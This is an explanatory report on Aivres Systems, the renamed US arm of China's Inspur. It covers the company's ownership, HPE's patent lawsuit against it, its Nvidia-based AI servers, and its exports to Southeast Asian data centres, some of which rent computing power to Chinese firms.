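# Aivres: Inspur's US server company after its rebranding

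## What is Aivres, and who owns it?

Aivres Systems Inc. is a company in Milpitas, California, that builds and sells computer servers, most notably for artificial intelligence. Until 2023 it was called Inspur Systems and was an American arm of Inspur, the largest server maker in China. The US government has since blacklisted its Chinese affiliates but not Aivres itself, and Nvidia has continued to supply it with chips that require a licence for export to China.

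Inspur Group is the top company in the corporate group. In its coverage of a 2024 lawsuit, the trade publication Data Center Dynamics ranked it third among the world's server manufacturers and noted that it also runs a cloud platform in China and has joint ventures there with IBM and Cisco. The next company down is Inspur Electronic Information Industry (Inspur Electronic), a server maker listed on the Shenzhen stock exchange. It also uses the names IEIT Systems and Inspur Information, so it can appear under three names in a single court file. The California company was Inspur Electronic's US distribution unit.

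An AI server maker usually buys the accelerator chips that do the calculating from Nvidia or a rival such as AMD, rather than designing its own. It installs several in one chassis with ordinary processors to direct them, memory, network cards, power supplies and cooling, then tests the machine and sells it to a data centre operator. Aivres's shareholders have drawn so much attention because the Milpitas company, like other server makers, owns the chips for a while and chooses, within the law, who gets them next.

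The blacklist is the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, keeps the list, and a committee of officials from the Commerce, Defense, State, Energy and Treasury departments decides who goes on it, as SiliconANGLE's *US imposes export restrictions on more Chinese tech firms* (2025) explains. Anyone who wants to supply a listed organisation with goods under US export rules first needs a licence, which BIS usually refuses. A listing is not a conviction, and it does not forbid Americans to buy from the firm. It applies only to the organisations it names, so it does not automatically cover a legally separate subsidiary. BIS issued a rule in September 2025 to change that for many foreign subsidiaries, but has since suspended it.

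### The change of name

BIS listed Inspur Group in March 2023 over work for the Chinese military. Inspur Systems was not listed, and it soon changed its name. The most exact date for the change comes from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), an American server maker that sued the Inspur companies in April 2024. HPE alleged that Inspur Systems became Aivres Systems on 1 May 2023, according to *Hewlett Packard Enterprises Co v. Inspur Group Co Ltd*, Ex Parte's automated digest of the complaint. HPE also alleged that another California affiliate, Inspur Asset Holdings, became Betapex on 18 September 2023.

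Those exact dates are a plaintiff's allegations, but the renaming itself is not in doubt. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motions to Dismiss in Part* describes Aivres as the former Inspur Systems without qualification, but uses "allegedly" for HPE's further claim that Inspur Group changed the name.

Inspur Electronic's filings are consistent with HPE's date. Asia Times reported in September 2026 that the company's interim report of August 2023 listed its wholly owned US distribution unit as Aivres Systems Inc., while an earlier filing had listed it as Inspur Systems. The company's 2023 annual report, published in April 2024, mentioned neither Aivres nor its US operations. Asia Times notes that between the two filings, in December 2023, the House Committee on Foreign Affairs urged BIS to trace the ownership of sanctioned firms. The timing is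 only weak evidence that Inspur Electronic left out the unit because of scrutiny from Washington.

Little else seems to have changed in California. Aivres kept the same offices and workforce, according to a New York Times investigation published on 6 September 2026, *How a Blacklisted Chinese Tech Giant Kept Buying America's Best A.I. Chips*, as summarized by the Indian news agency IANS in *How blacklisted Chinese firm gained access to America's latest AI chip tech* (2026). An Aivres sign replaced the Inspur sign at the Silicon Valley office soon after the listing, according to *美國禁令爆大漏洞！中企「換招牌、繞道」拿到輝達AI晶片* (2026), an account of the same investigation in the Taiwanese newspaper Liberty Times. The New York Times reporters visited sites in California, China and Southeast Asia and reviewed thousands of shipping records, corporate documents and contracts. Neither Inspur nor Aivres answered their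 request for comment.

The continuity of staff and premises makes it hard to regard Aivres as a new firm that merely took over some assets. It is weaker evidence about who owns the company, since shareholders can change while the staff and offices stay the same.

### Who holds the shares

In the best-documented account, Inspur Electronic owned all of Aivres, and Inspur Group owned a third of Inspur Electronic. The Wall Street Journal reported this in March 2025, citing WireScreen, a provider of data on Chinese companies. SiliconANGLE reported the same ownership that month, when BIS added six Inspur subsidiaries, including Inspur Electronic, to the Entity List. HPE had alleged in its April 2024 complaint that Aivres, Betapex and the Singapore company KAYTUS were all wholly owned "indirect subsidiaries" of Inspur Electronic. If "indirect" is right, there is at least one holding company between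 Inspur Electronic and Aivres.

Stock exchange disclosures cover the upper link in the ownership chain, between Inspur Group and Inspur Electronic. Inspur Group finished a round of share purchases in October 2025 that raised its holding in Inspur Electronic to 32.04%, or 32.43% together with an affiliate, Inspur Software Technology. These figures come from FilingReader's *Inspur Electronic completes share buyback, major shareholder increases stake* (2025), a machine-written summary of the filing. The summary also lists Inspur Group as the controlling shareholder; a third of the votes can be enough for control when many small investors hold the rest.

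Some later reports reduce this ownership chain to one number. The Wall Street Journal covered Aivres again in November 2025, in a story about Nvidia chips in Indonesia, and PC Gamer relayed the Journal's description of a parent company one-third owned by Inspur. Asia Times, drawing on the same story, reported that Inspur held a 33% stake in Aivres itself. Tom's Hardware wrote only that "some claim" Inspur owns part of Aivres.

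These descriptions differ in who controls Aivres. If Inspur Group held 33% of Aivres directly, the owners of the other 67% could outvote it. In the chain that WireScreen found, Inspur Electronic owns 100% of Aivres and can choose its directors, and Inspur Group is the controlling shareholder of Inspur Electronic. The 33% is then a measure of Inspur Group's economic interest and a poor guide to its control. Multiplying the holdings along the chain (0.3204 × 1.00) puts that interest at about 32 cents in each dollar of Aivres's profit.

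The slip has legal consequences too, because BIS's suspended rule on subsidiaries has a threshold of 50%. Asia Times put Aivres below the threshold on the strength of the 33%. But that calculation skips Inspur Electronic, which has itself been on the Entity List since March 2025 and which, in the chain, owns the whole company. (Whether the rule could reach a US company at all is a separate matter.)

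Chinese commentators have given two competing accounts of who owns Aivres, both unconfirmed. A columnist on the finance site Eastmoney, quoted by Asia Times, wrote that Aivres's relationship with Inspur Electronic changed after the 2023 interim report and that the two are now sister companies. He was arguing that sanctions on Aivres would not hurt Inspur Electronic's shares, which had just fallen 3.8% on the Monday after the Times investigation. Other pundits have claimed, without citing an official announcement, that Aivres is now fully controlled by China Greatwall Technology Group, which belongs to the central government and is not on the Entity List.

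Aivres's absence from the 2023 annual report is consistent with either account, since a company stops reporting a subsidiary once it has sold it. It is also consistent with Inspur Electronic still owning Aivres and preferring not to name it. WireScreen data still showed Inspur Electronic as sole owner in March 2025, eleven months after that report, which suggests there was no early sale, although commercial databases can lag behind events. Even if Aivres is now a sister company, it would still share a parent with the other Inspur companies. The obvious candidate is Inspur Group, the first of them that BIS listed.

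The latest major investigation, CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* (2026), published on 25 November, also concludes that Aivres is Chinese-owned. Its reporter, Josh Boswell, describes a second Californian customer of Nvidia as Chinese-owned too. This is RiCloud AI, a data-centre firm in San Jose that gained Nvidia partner status about ten weeks after its incorporation and whose parent, Yuxing InfoTech, has its headquarters in Shenzhen. CBS drew on dozens of corporate filings and on court records, according to Faisal's *CBS Investigation* (2026), an article on the technology site Paktechstan.

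Faisal's account of the findings relies on two facts about Aivres, its old name, which it shared with its Chinese parent, and the parent's listing in March 2023. Kommersant's *CBS* (2026), a short report in the Russian business daily, makes the same two points. Neither account gives an ownership percentage or names an intermediate owner, so the investigation supports the general conclusion about who owns Aivres but doesn't show whether the ownership chain or a competing account is correct. AIAIAI.FYI's *CBS News finds Nvidia sells top AI chips* (2026) notes that the US government has accused neither RiCloud AI nor Aivres of wrongdoing.

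### Traces in product records

Product certification documents also link Inspur and Aivres. SUSE, a German company that sells a version of the Linux operating system to businesses, certifies servers that work with its software and publishes a bulletin for each one. One bulletin gives inspur.com as the address for product details but lists Aivres Systems Inc., 1501 McCarthy Blvd., Milpitas, as the contact for the tested configuration. In a bulletin of 9 January 2026 for a rack server with two AMD processors, SUSE (2026) lists the manufacturer as Inspur Electronic, with a contact address in Beijing, but the link for product details leads to aivres.com.

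The January bulletin is the more interesting of the two because it dates from almost three years after Inspur Group's listing and nearly ten months after Inspur Electronic's. It suggests that the two companies still had a product in common. It cannot prove ownership, because the two names could also appear together if one company were the other's distributor, design licensee or former subsidiary.

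Whoever filled in the form may also have been careless. According to the bulletin's notes, the testers installed a version of SUSE's operating system built for Itanium, a discontinued Intel chip family. That version cannot run on a machine with AMD processors. The note looks like a leftover from an older template, and the web address could be one too.

### HPE's lawsuit

HPE's lawsuit came closest to putting the question of control before a judge. HPE sued Inspur Group, Inspur Electronic, Aivres, Betapex, Inspur USA and KAYTUS on 15 April 2024 in the federal court for the Northern District of California. It dropped Inspur USA as a defendant that September.

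The five patents concern server management. They cover ways to reach a computer's serial port over a network even after the computer has crashed, poll equipment for its power use and raise an alarm, make a remote storage device behave like a local one, configure a storage array from its own controller, and run a management web server on a separate chip. HPE said that it first approached Inspur about licences in August 2021 and sent a letter identifying the patents in February 2022, but that neither led to a discussion. By July 2024, HPE was seeking more than $200 million, Bloomberg Law reported in *HP Enterprises to Seek $200 Million From Inspur in Patent Suit* (2024).

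As part of its accusation, HPE alleged that Inspur had replaced its brand with new names on products sold in the United States, partly to hide the infringement and partly to keep trading there despite the Entity List. As evidence, HPE offered a table of four servers that it considered the same product under different brands, and it called the Aivres KR2280-X2 identical to the KAYTUS KR2280V2, Data Center Dynamics reported. HPE pleaded much of this "on information and belief", meaning that it believed the claims but did not know them first-hand. By HPE's own dates, the name changed about fifteen months after its patent letter and two months after the listing, so the listing is much more likely to have been the cause.

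In the defendants' motions to dismiss, Aivres and Betapex argued that two of the patents covered subject matter that cannot be patented, and Inspur Electronic and KAYTUS joined them. Betapex asked the court to dismiss every claim against it, and Inspur Electronic challenged the claims that it had infringed wilfully or induced others to infringe. Inspur Group and KAYTUS argued that the court had no jurisdiction over them. The motions mostly did not address whether the servers infringed.

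Inspur Group's deputy manager said in a declaration that the group had no offices or employees in the United States, had never made or sold the products in dispute, had received no revenue from them, and had no decision-making authority over the other defendants' business. HPE replied with screenshots of the group's website, which in 2023 listed Inspur Systems, at its Milpitas address, as the "US Main Office". Technical documents on the site tied the products to Inspur Group's commercial terms and offered support through inspur.com email addresses and American phone numbers. The US District Court for the Northern District of California pointed out that the declarations did not dispute any of this.

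The screenshots are hard to reconcile with a claim to have had no American office, but they do not show who made decisions in Milpitas or what happened after the renaming. The denial of authority is harder to judge. Inspur Group is the controlling shareholder of Inspur Electronic, which is in some tension with the denial, though a controlling shareholder can still let a subsidiary's managers run it.

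Judge Jon Tigar found the facts disputed enough to need more evidence, so on 10 March 2025 he allowed HPE limited discovery (the compulsory exchange of evidence) into Inspur Group's American ties. He also denied KAYTUS's motion and let claims on three of the five patents proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *HP Enterprise Gets Go-Ahead to Probe Blacklisted Firm’s US Ties* (2025). HPE had a month to amend the rest of its complaint.

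The judge ended the case on 1 April 2025 after the parties told him they had a deal in principle, according to Law360's *Hewlett Packard Enterprise Company v. Inspur Group Co., Ltd. et al* (2025). PatSnap, a patent-data company, reports that the terms are confidential and that the case was dismissed "with prejudice", which bars HPE from bringing the same claims again. The settlement came three weeks after the order for discovery, and the court never ruled on whether Inspur Group controlled Aivres.

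## What does Aivres build, and what is known of its US customers?

Nvidia sells its AI chips, usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), to server makers in several forms, which leave different amounts of the server for a company like Aivres to design. The simplest is a card that plugs into a standard slot, with the server maker choosing almost everything else. Aivres' datasheet *KR6268 6U 8-GPU AI Training Server with NVIDIA PCIe GPUs* (2025) describes a server that takes eight such cards, two Intel Xeon 6 processors and 32 memory modules. For heavier work, Nvidia supplies a finished board with eight GPUs wired together, and for the heaviest, it provides the design of a whole cabinet.

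Makers who buy the same chips still lay out their machines differently. The server-review website ServeTheHome toured the company's stand at Nvidia's annual conference and, in *Aivres NVIDIA Vera Rubin at its NVIDIA GTC 2026 Booth*, picked out the KR6278, another server for GPU cards. It has extra expansion slots at the front, where many competing designs have power supplies. After the sale, the maker also stocks spare parts and issues updates for the built-in software.

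### The KR6288

The KR6288 is the best-documented machine in the range because of ServeTheHome's *Aivres KR6288 NVIDIA HGX H200 Server Review*, which Patrick Kennedy published in December 2024. Aivres lent the server, and the site labelled the review as sponsored. That is a reason to discount the review's praise, such as its ranking of the machine above some competitors, but less of a reason to discount its parts list and power figures.

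The KR6288 is six rack units (about 27 centimetres) high and is almost two computers in one box. The lower part holds Nvidia's board with eight H200 GPUs, from the generation before Blackwell. Each H200 has 141 GB of very fast memory, for a total of 1,128 GB. Four NVLink switch chips on the board carry data between the GPUs over Nvidia's own high-speed links, so a model too big for one GPU can spread across all eight. The board slides out on a tray so that technicians can quickly reach GPUs that fail.

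The upper part is much like an ordinary server, with two Intel Xeon processors that have 16 memory slots each. Giving the processors even twice as much memory as the GPUs takes about 2,256 GB, and filling all 32 slots with 64 GB modules provides slightly less, 2,048 GB.

Connecting all the parts is harder because they need 304 data lanes, and two Xeons of that generation have 160. The eight GPUs and nine network cards need 16 lanes each, and eight solid-state drives need four each. Aivres makes up the difference with switch chips, which let several devices share a processor's lanes. ServeTheHome points out that the switches also let a GPU send data to a network card without going through a processor.

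Eight of the network cards, one per GPU, handle traffic between GPUs in different servers. The ninth connects the machine to the rest of the data centre. All nine run at 400 gigabits per second, giving the server a total of 3.6 terabits per second, more than the capacity of a switch with 32 100-gigabit ports.

ServeTheHome puts the machine's power consumption at over 2 kW when idle and over 10 kW at peak. The GPUs account for 5.6 kW of the peak at their official 700 watts each, the processors and memory can use more than 1 kW, and fans add roughly 15%. Two 3.2 kW power supplies feed the ordinary components at 12 volts, and six 2.7 kW supplies, including one spare, feed the GPU board at 54 volts. In its review of a competing Supermicro server, ServeTheHome found that a taller chassis cut power use by a few percent compared with a six-unit design.

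Performance differs little between makers. With the GPUs at 700 watts, the KR6288 and two other H200 servers performed within a few percent of one another. Nvidia's board does nearly all of the work that AI customers care about, so a buyer loses little speed by choosing Aivres over a better-known brand, or by leaving it for one. The choice depends more on price, delivery and support. A Newegg retail listing, *Supermicro 8U GPU SuperServer (AS -8125GS-TNHR-G1)*, shows a price of $285,226 for a comparable eight-H200 machine.

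### The GB200 rack

A GB200 rack extends the same idea from eight GPUs to 72. Nvidia's *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform Arrives to Power a New Era of Computing* (2024) describes its building block, which joins two Blackwell GPUs to one Grace, Nvidia's own general-purpose processor. The rack holds 36 of these blocks. AMAX's *LiquidMax® RackScale 72* (2025) describes the next version, the GB300, as having 18 trays with four GPUs and two processors each, plus nine trays of NVLink switches. On the racks that Aivres exhibited in 2026, ServeTheHome saw a spine of thousands of copper wires linking the trays at the back, and a metal bar supplying all the trays with power.

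The wiring is meant to speed up communication between chips. GPUs that share a large model constantly exchange intermediate results and can spend much of their time waiting for data. A Blackwell GPU can send 900 gigabytes a second over NVLink and receive as much. To reach another server, a GPU in the KR6288 needs a 400-gigabit network card, which carries 50 gigabytes a second each way, an eighteenth as much. NVLink connects each GPU to 71 others in a GB200 rack, compared with seven in the KR6288, which is why Nvidia says the rack "acts as a single GPU". Nvidia also advertises up to 30 times the performance of the same number of older H100s at running language models, which is a vendor's best case.

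Packing the chips so closely concentrates their heat. GIGABYTE's *NVIDIA GB200 NVL72* gives a power draw of up to 130 kW per rack, roughly that of thirteen KR6288s at full load. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat, so makers attach metal plates to the hottest parts, run coolant through the plates, then cool the liquid and recirculate it, as the South Korean outlet iNews24 (2026) explains in a report on Supermicro's newest racks. Air still does some of the cooling. In Lenovo's version of the GB300 rack, liquid removes 118 kW of heat and air removes 18 kW.

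This makes the rack much harder to deliver than a server shipped in a box. The manufacturer needs leak-free plumbing and a site where it can run 130 kW machines before shipping them. Before the first deliveries, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo wrote that Nvidia and its suppliers needed more time to solve "unprecedented technology issues", according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA's new GB200 NVL72 AI server*. Supermicro sells its GB200 rack with networking and on-site installation, a sign that customers need a lot of help.

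Aivres has sold 32 GB200 racks to Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company. At the 2026 conference, it showed a GB300 rack and a rack for Vera Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, under its own model numbers. It also showed a cabinet of six liquid-cooled servers with eight GPUs each. With 48 GPUs in total, the cabinet suits data centres that cannot power or cool a 72-GPU rack.

### Standing with Nvidia and AMD

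Nvidia has repeatedly named Aivres as a maker of its newest systems. In March 2024, a year after BIS listed Inspur Group, Nvidia included Aivres among 17 companies that it expected to build Blackwell servers. Aivres also appeared in Nvidia's March 2025 list for the improved Blackwell Ultra chips, which IT-Online reproduced. BIS listed Inspur Electronic later that month, but in August 2025 Nvidia still named Aivres, misspelt as "Airves", among the firms bringing its RTX PRO servers to market.

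Nvidia most recently named Aivres in *NVIDIA Vera Rubin Ramps Into Full Production to Power Agentic AI Factories Worldwide* (2026), dated 31 May. Nvidia's list of 29 companies includes several software or storage firms, such as MinIO and WEKA, though the New York Times investigation described Aivres as one of more than 20 companies in full production of the new systems. The list shows that Nvidia counted Aivres as a current partner, but not how many racks Aivres was making. Nvidia did not expect production shipments until the autumn.

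Aivres does not appear in two shorter lists that Nvidia published the same day. The list in the same announcement names the firms adopting Nvidia's blueprint for entire data centres, and the list in a separate Nvidia (2026) release names makers of servers built around the Vera processor alone. Both also omit ASRock Rack, Inventec and MSI, so there is little reason to think Nvidia singled out Aivres.

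Aivres has also held "elite" status, a tier in Nvidia's partner programme. The Liberty Times account of the New York Times investigation describes this in the past tense and gives no dates, so it is unclear whether Aivres still has it.

The connection with AMD is less prominent. According to Liberty Times, Aivres sells AI servers that use AMD technology. That could mean AMD's accelerators, which compete with Nvidia's, but the documented examples use AMD's general-purpose processors. Red Hat's *AIVRES KR6288-E3-A0-R0-00*, an entry in a software company's catalogue of certified hardware, describes a KR6288 with two AMD processors in place of the Intel ones and the same eight Nvidia H200s. Ubuntu's *Aivres Systems Inc. KR1280V2* records the April 2026 certification of an ordinary Aivres server with an AMD processor. Certification means that an operating system works on the machine and doesn't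 indicate Aivres's rank as an AMD partner.

Neither AMD nor Nvidia is known to have changed Aivres's standing since the New York Times published its findings in September 2026. AMD declined to comment to the newspaper. Nvidia spokesman John Rizzo replied that the company does not support the diversion of its products and works with well-known partners to keep sales within US export rules. On 25 November, CBS News still described Aivres as a buyer of Nvidia's most advanced chips.

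*Nvidia Puts Enterprise Pressure On Intel, AMD With Vera RTX Pro Servers* (Martin, 2026) reports that Nvidia announced another line of servers on 1 December, to come from Cisco, Dell, HPE, Lenovo and "other vendors", which may or may not include Aivres. On the same day, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a closed congressional hearing that the company had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them to China.

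### Buyers in the United States

Very little is publicly known about Aivres's US customers. In March 2025 SiliconANGLE wrote that the company "is believed to have customers in the U.S., Japan and other markets", but named none. HPE also alleged US sales in its lawsuit, but the claim was not tested because the case settled. Published accounts of the New York Times and CBS investigations do not identify a US customer.

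Foreign buyers are easier to identify than US ones. Besides Indosat, they include Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian firm that was planning to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia with servers from Aivres, according to The Manila Times' *China's ByteDance gets access to top Nvidia AI chips* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The difference may be partly because exports leave shipping records of the kind the New York Times used, whereas a truckload of servers from Milpitas to a data centre in Nevada would not. The $5.6 billion in exports that the New York Times counted therefore does not show whether domestic sales are large or negligible.

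Product pages and partner lists don't identify Aivres's US customers either. In a March 2024 announcement, Nvidia named American companies that it expected to adopt Blackwell, including Amazon, Meta and xAI. It listed server makers separately and did not say which companies they would supply. ServeTheHome ran the KR6288 in data-centre racks it rented, but the machine was on loan.

The place of assembly is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* traces the Indonesian racks to California, where Nvidia sells chips to Aivres. Finished machines were exported from the United States, but Aivres or a contractor could have done some of the assembly elsewhere. No US reseller or public contract appears in this coverage.

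### What an American buyer would have to weigh

The most concrete risk is a supply interruption. Aivres was not on the Entity List in September 2026, according to Asia Times, but Inspur Group and Inspur Electronic are on it. Liberty Times reports that US officials have begun to look into Aivres's business but that the state of the inquiry is unclear. It is not known whether they will act against the company.

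If the government cut Aivres off from Nvidia's chips, machines already in use would keep running, but customers would have trouble with undelivered orders and failed parts. For a KR6288, the disruption might be modest, since Nvidia makes the GPU board and other companies build servers around the same one. But the trays, power connections and built-in software are specific to the machine, so a buyer would need spares or another firm able to service them. The owner of a 72-GPU rack would have more to lose, because a fault in the cooling or wiring can affect many GPUs at once. Nvidia's common rack design should make it easier for another maker to step in, though nobody has had to test this with an Aivres rack.

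Security worries centre on firmware, the software built into the hardware. Servers of this kind usually have a small management computer that can restart the machine or change its settings even when the main system is off, so whoever controls its updates has considerable power over the server. A cautious buyer from a Chinese-owned supplier would ask who writes and signs those updates. Several companies may be involved. Ubuntu's record for an Aivres KR2280, for example, shows start-up firmware from the US firm American Megatrends. The press investigations are about where Aivres's chips went, and the published accounts of them do not allege a hidden back door in its servers, so that fear remains speculative.

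Government agencies and their contractors face purchasing laws that are separate from the Entity List. Section 889 of the 2019 defence authorization act restricts federal purchases, but it names only Huawei, ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua. From 30 June 2026, section 805 of the 2024 act bars the Defense Department from contracting with companies on its list of Chinese military companies, or with firms they control. Whether the Pentagon can lawfully buy from Aivres could therefore depend on who controls the company, which is disputed.

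## Where did Aivres's exports go?

Most of the Aivres exports that journalists have traced went to data centres in Southeast Asia, some of which rent computing power to Chinese companies. The best-documented sale, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, was fairly small.

### The Indosat racks

The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat had bought 32 GB200 racks from Aivres for about $100 million, or about $3.1 million per rack. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, so the purchase included 2,304 chips and works out to roughly $43,000 per chip. The chips themselves cost less than that, because the rack price also covers the processors, switches and cooling.

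According to the Journal's unnamed sources, Aivres found Indosat a customer before Indosat bought the machines. The customer was INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. Its founder, Qi Yuan, is a Chinese-born American citizen who heads the AI institute at Fudan University. Tom's Hardware reports that the university had representatives in the negotiations, while PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia* mentions only representatives of Qi. Both report that INF Tech signed the contract. If the sources are right, Aivres knew when it sold the racks that a Chinese company would use them.

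Accounts of the Journal's story differ on where the racks ended up. Tom's Hardware reports that they were installed at Indosat's site in Jakarta by October 2025. PC Gamer says they were delivered to "Chinese shores", and Asia Times also says Aivres servers were diverted into China after reaching Southeast Asia.

The other reported details fit Jakarta much better. PC Gamer itself reports that export lawyers told the Journal the arrangement complied with the US rules of the time. Sending Blackwell chips on to China would have required a licence, and none of these accounts mentions one. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, also spoke of serving customers from outside Indonesia, which is consistent with the company renting out machines in Indonesia.

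The Indosat deal is therefore a case of remote access. INF Tech can send its data and programs to Jakarta over a network, train a model on Indosat's machines and copy the finished model back to Shanghai without any chips entering China. Diversion would mean moving the racks to a place or user that the export rules forbid. A Chinese company can get a powerful model either way, but with remote access the hardware stays in Indonesia, where Indosat can switch it off and officials can inspect it.

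Opponents of such deals worry more about what Beijing could later require of INF Tech than about the company's current work. They argue that the Chinese government can compel even a private company to cooperate with the state. INF Tech told the Journal that it does no research with military applications and complies with US export controls. Sinha said that American and Chinese customers face the same regulations and that Indosat supports those that meet them.

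Thea Kendler, who oversaw export administration at the Commerce Department under President Biden, told the Journal that a rule issued in Biden's last days in office would have let the government examine the customers for such chips as well as the exporter. The Trump administration chose not to enforce it, which in her view left the checking to companies. Nvidia replied that its compliance team evaluates partners before they receive its products, and criticised the Biden controls for costing taxpayers money and helping foreign rivals. Aivres did not respond.

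### The $5.6 billion in exports

The New York Times investigation of September 2026 found that Aivres had exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026, an average of about $240 million a month. More than $3 billion of that was for computers with Blackwell chips. At Indosat's price, $3 billion would buy about 960 racks with a total of 69,000 chips, though some of the machines may have been smaller servers. The reporters used trade records compiled by the company ImportGenius, other documents, site visits, and interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, technology executives and analysts.

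Trade records are good evidence of who sold what to whom, but they cannot establish who used a machine after it arrived, so the Times had to look at the buyers. Liberty Times describes them as data centres and technology companies, some of which provide cloud computing to Chinese groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. This is evidence that Chinese companies had remote access on a large scale, but it does not establish that every machine in the $5.6 billion served a Chinese customer.

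Eastern Mirror, an Indian newspaper, carried an agency report that the goods went first to Southeast Asia and "were diverted to China". But Liberty Times and Asia Times describe the $5.6 billion as exports to Southeast Asia, and the cloud services that the Times found would make little sense if all the hardware had been sent on to China. The claim of wholesale diversion seems to come from mistaking Chinese use of the chips for Chinese possession of them.

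Inspur, Aivres, Alibaba and ByteDance did not answer the newspaper's questions, and Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was one of Aivres's customers, did not comment. Nvidia replied that it does not support diversion, but this largely fails to address remote access, since a partner can rent out chips without diverting them.

Aolani Cloud's plan to install about 500 Aivres systems in Malaysia was much larger than the Indosat deal. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2026 that the systems were for ByteDance's use. The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026) gives the total as roughly 36,000 chips and the cost as more than $2.5 billion. That is 72 chips per system, so the systems are probably full racks. The price is about $69,000 a chip, 60% above Indosat's, perhaps because it includes more networking or other equipment.

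This, too, would be remote access, but the reports describe a plan rather than a completed delivery. Aolani said it was then operating only about $100 million of hardware, according to W.Media's *ByteDance deploys 36,000 Nvidea B200 chips worth US$ 2.5 billion in Malaysia* (2026). The order would therefore have increased its stock about 25-fold. It is unclear how much Aivres delivered before November 2026. That month, a new US chip rule led Nvidia to tell server makers to stop shipments to Malaysia and three neighbouring countries, according to a Financial Times report cited in Inquisitr's *Nvidia orders 4-country server shipment halt, Financial Times reports* (2026).

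### Megaspeed and Alibaba

Megaspeed is the largest known buyer of Aivres's machines. Alice Huang founded the company in 2023, and it became Nvidia's biggest customer in Southeast Asia. Its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, imported $4.6 billion of goods between December 2024 and January 2026, including $4.0 billion from Aivres, according to trade records cited by Culper Research (2026). Culper is a short seller that had bet against Nvidia's shares, so it had a financial reason to make the trade look alarming. But C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, also gives $4.6 billion for Megaspeed's imports, though over a longer period, 2022 to 2025.

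If Culper and the Times counted the same kinds of shipment, one customer, Speedmatrix, accounts for about 70% of Aivres's $5.6 billion in known exports.

Reuters has since reviewed 110 internal Megaspeed contract approvals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026), which carries the news agency's list of the largest transactions, gives these orders from Speedmatrix to Aivres:

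| Order | Units | Value | Value per unit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GB300 modules, July 2025 | 249 | $804 million | $3.23 million |
| H100 servers | 2,362 | $578 million | $245,000 |
| H200 servers | 2,248 | $547 million | $243,000 |
| H100 servers | 1,088 | $265 million | $244,000 |
| H200 servers, after an amendment | 818 | $199 million | $243,000 |

The price of a GB300 "module" is close to what Indosat paid for a GB200 rack, which suggests that each module is also a rack of 72 chips. The other prices are plausible for servers with eight chips. If both assumptions are right, the five orders cover about 70,000 chips, about 30 times as many as Indosat bought. Speedmatrix also ordered $136 million of extra components for the GB300 modules, bringing the total to about $2.5 billion.

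Reuters could not establish which orders Aivres filled. The trade records indicate that Aivres shipped goods on this scale to Malaysia, but they do not match each shipment to an order.

Megaspeed's own main customer in the documents was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Two entries from March 2025 list refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440 Blackwell systems, under an agreement to supply computing power until March 2028. Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per system, slightly more than Speedmatrix agreed to pay Aivres for a GB300 module. Alibaba's subsidiary seems to have deposited roughly the purchase price of machines it would then rent.

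Apex also had an agreement for 2,248 computing modules, exactly the number of H200 servers in one of Speedmatrix's orders to Aivres. The match could be a coincidence, but Megaspeed may well have bought those servers to fill that contract. Culper found that Speedmatrix had pledged its entire business as collateral to Apex in June 2024, two months before Speedmatrix began operating. The pledge gave Apex more financial power over its supplier than an ordinary tenant has, but Apex still does not have the chips in China.

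This is strong circumstantial evidence that Aivres supplied machines meant for Alibaba's remote use, but it does not directly prove that Alibaba used them. The documents do not identify the end users or disclose whether Chinese companies accessed the chips remotely, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), which carries the main Reuters story. They also do not show any hardware reaching China.

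### Did Megaspeed's machines reach China?

The evidence for diversion is weaker, though it has been growing. The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales*, an earlier investigation of Megaspeed, distinguished Chinese companies' use of data centres in Southeast Asia, which is a legal grey area, from illegal networks that smuggle chips into China. US and Singaporean officials have been examining whether Megaspeed took part in the smuggling, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*.

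On 23 November 2026 the US government blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex over the possible diversion of advanced computing equipment. Alibaba disputes the listing of Apex and says the subsidiary never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing and says Alice Huang left in August 2025.

Bridge Data Centres, an operator in the region, reportedly dropped Megaspeed as a tenant in April 2026 and declined to explain why. The most specific allegation comes from an unnamed source, who told Culper that Megaspeed had been caught installing "dummy servers" at Bridge's facilities and diverting the real hardware. If that happened in Malaysia, some of the missing machines were probably Aivres's, given how much of Speedmatrix's equipment came from Milpitas. But one anonymous source, quoted by a firm with a stake in the outcome, is weak evidence for such a serious claim.

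Bloomberg later reported that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang, Megaspeed's founder (carried by Free Malaysia Today as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, 2026). That link raises the question of whether the chips came through Megaspeed, but it does not identify who made the servers.

In one case, the manufacturer is known to be the Taiwanese company Gigabyte. It said that a server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was one it had shipped to Malaysia, according to TechSpot's *Gigabyte says server with banned Nvidia chips found in Shanghai was shipped* (2026). Diversion through Malaysia is therefore a real risk, but no comparable find has tied an Aivres server to China.

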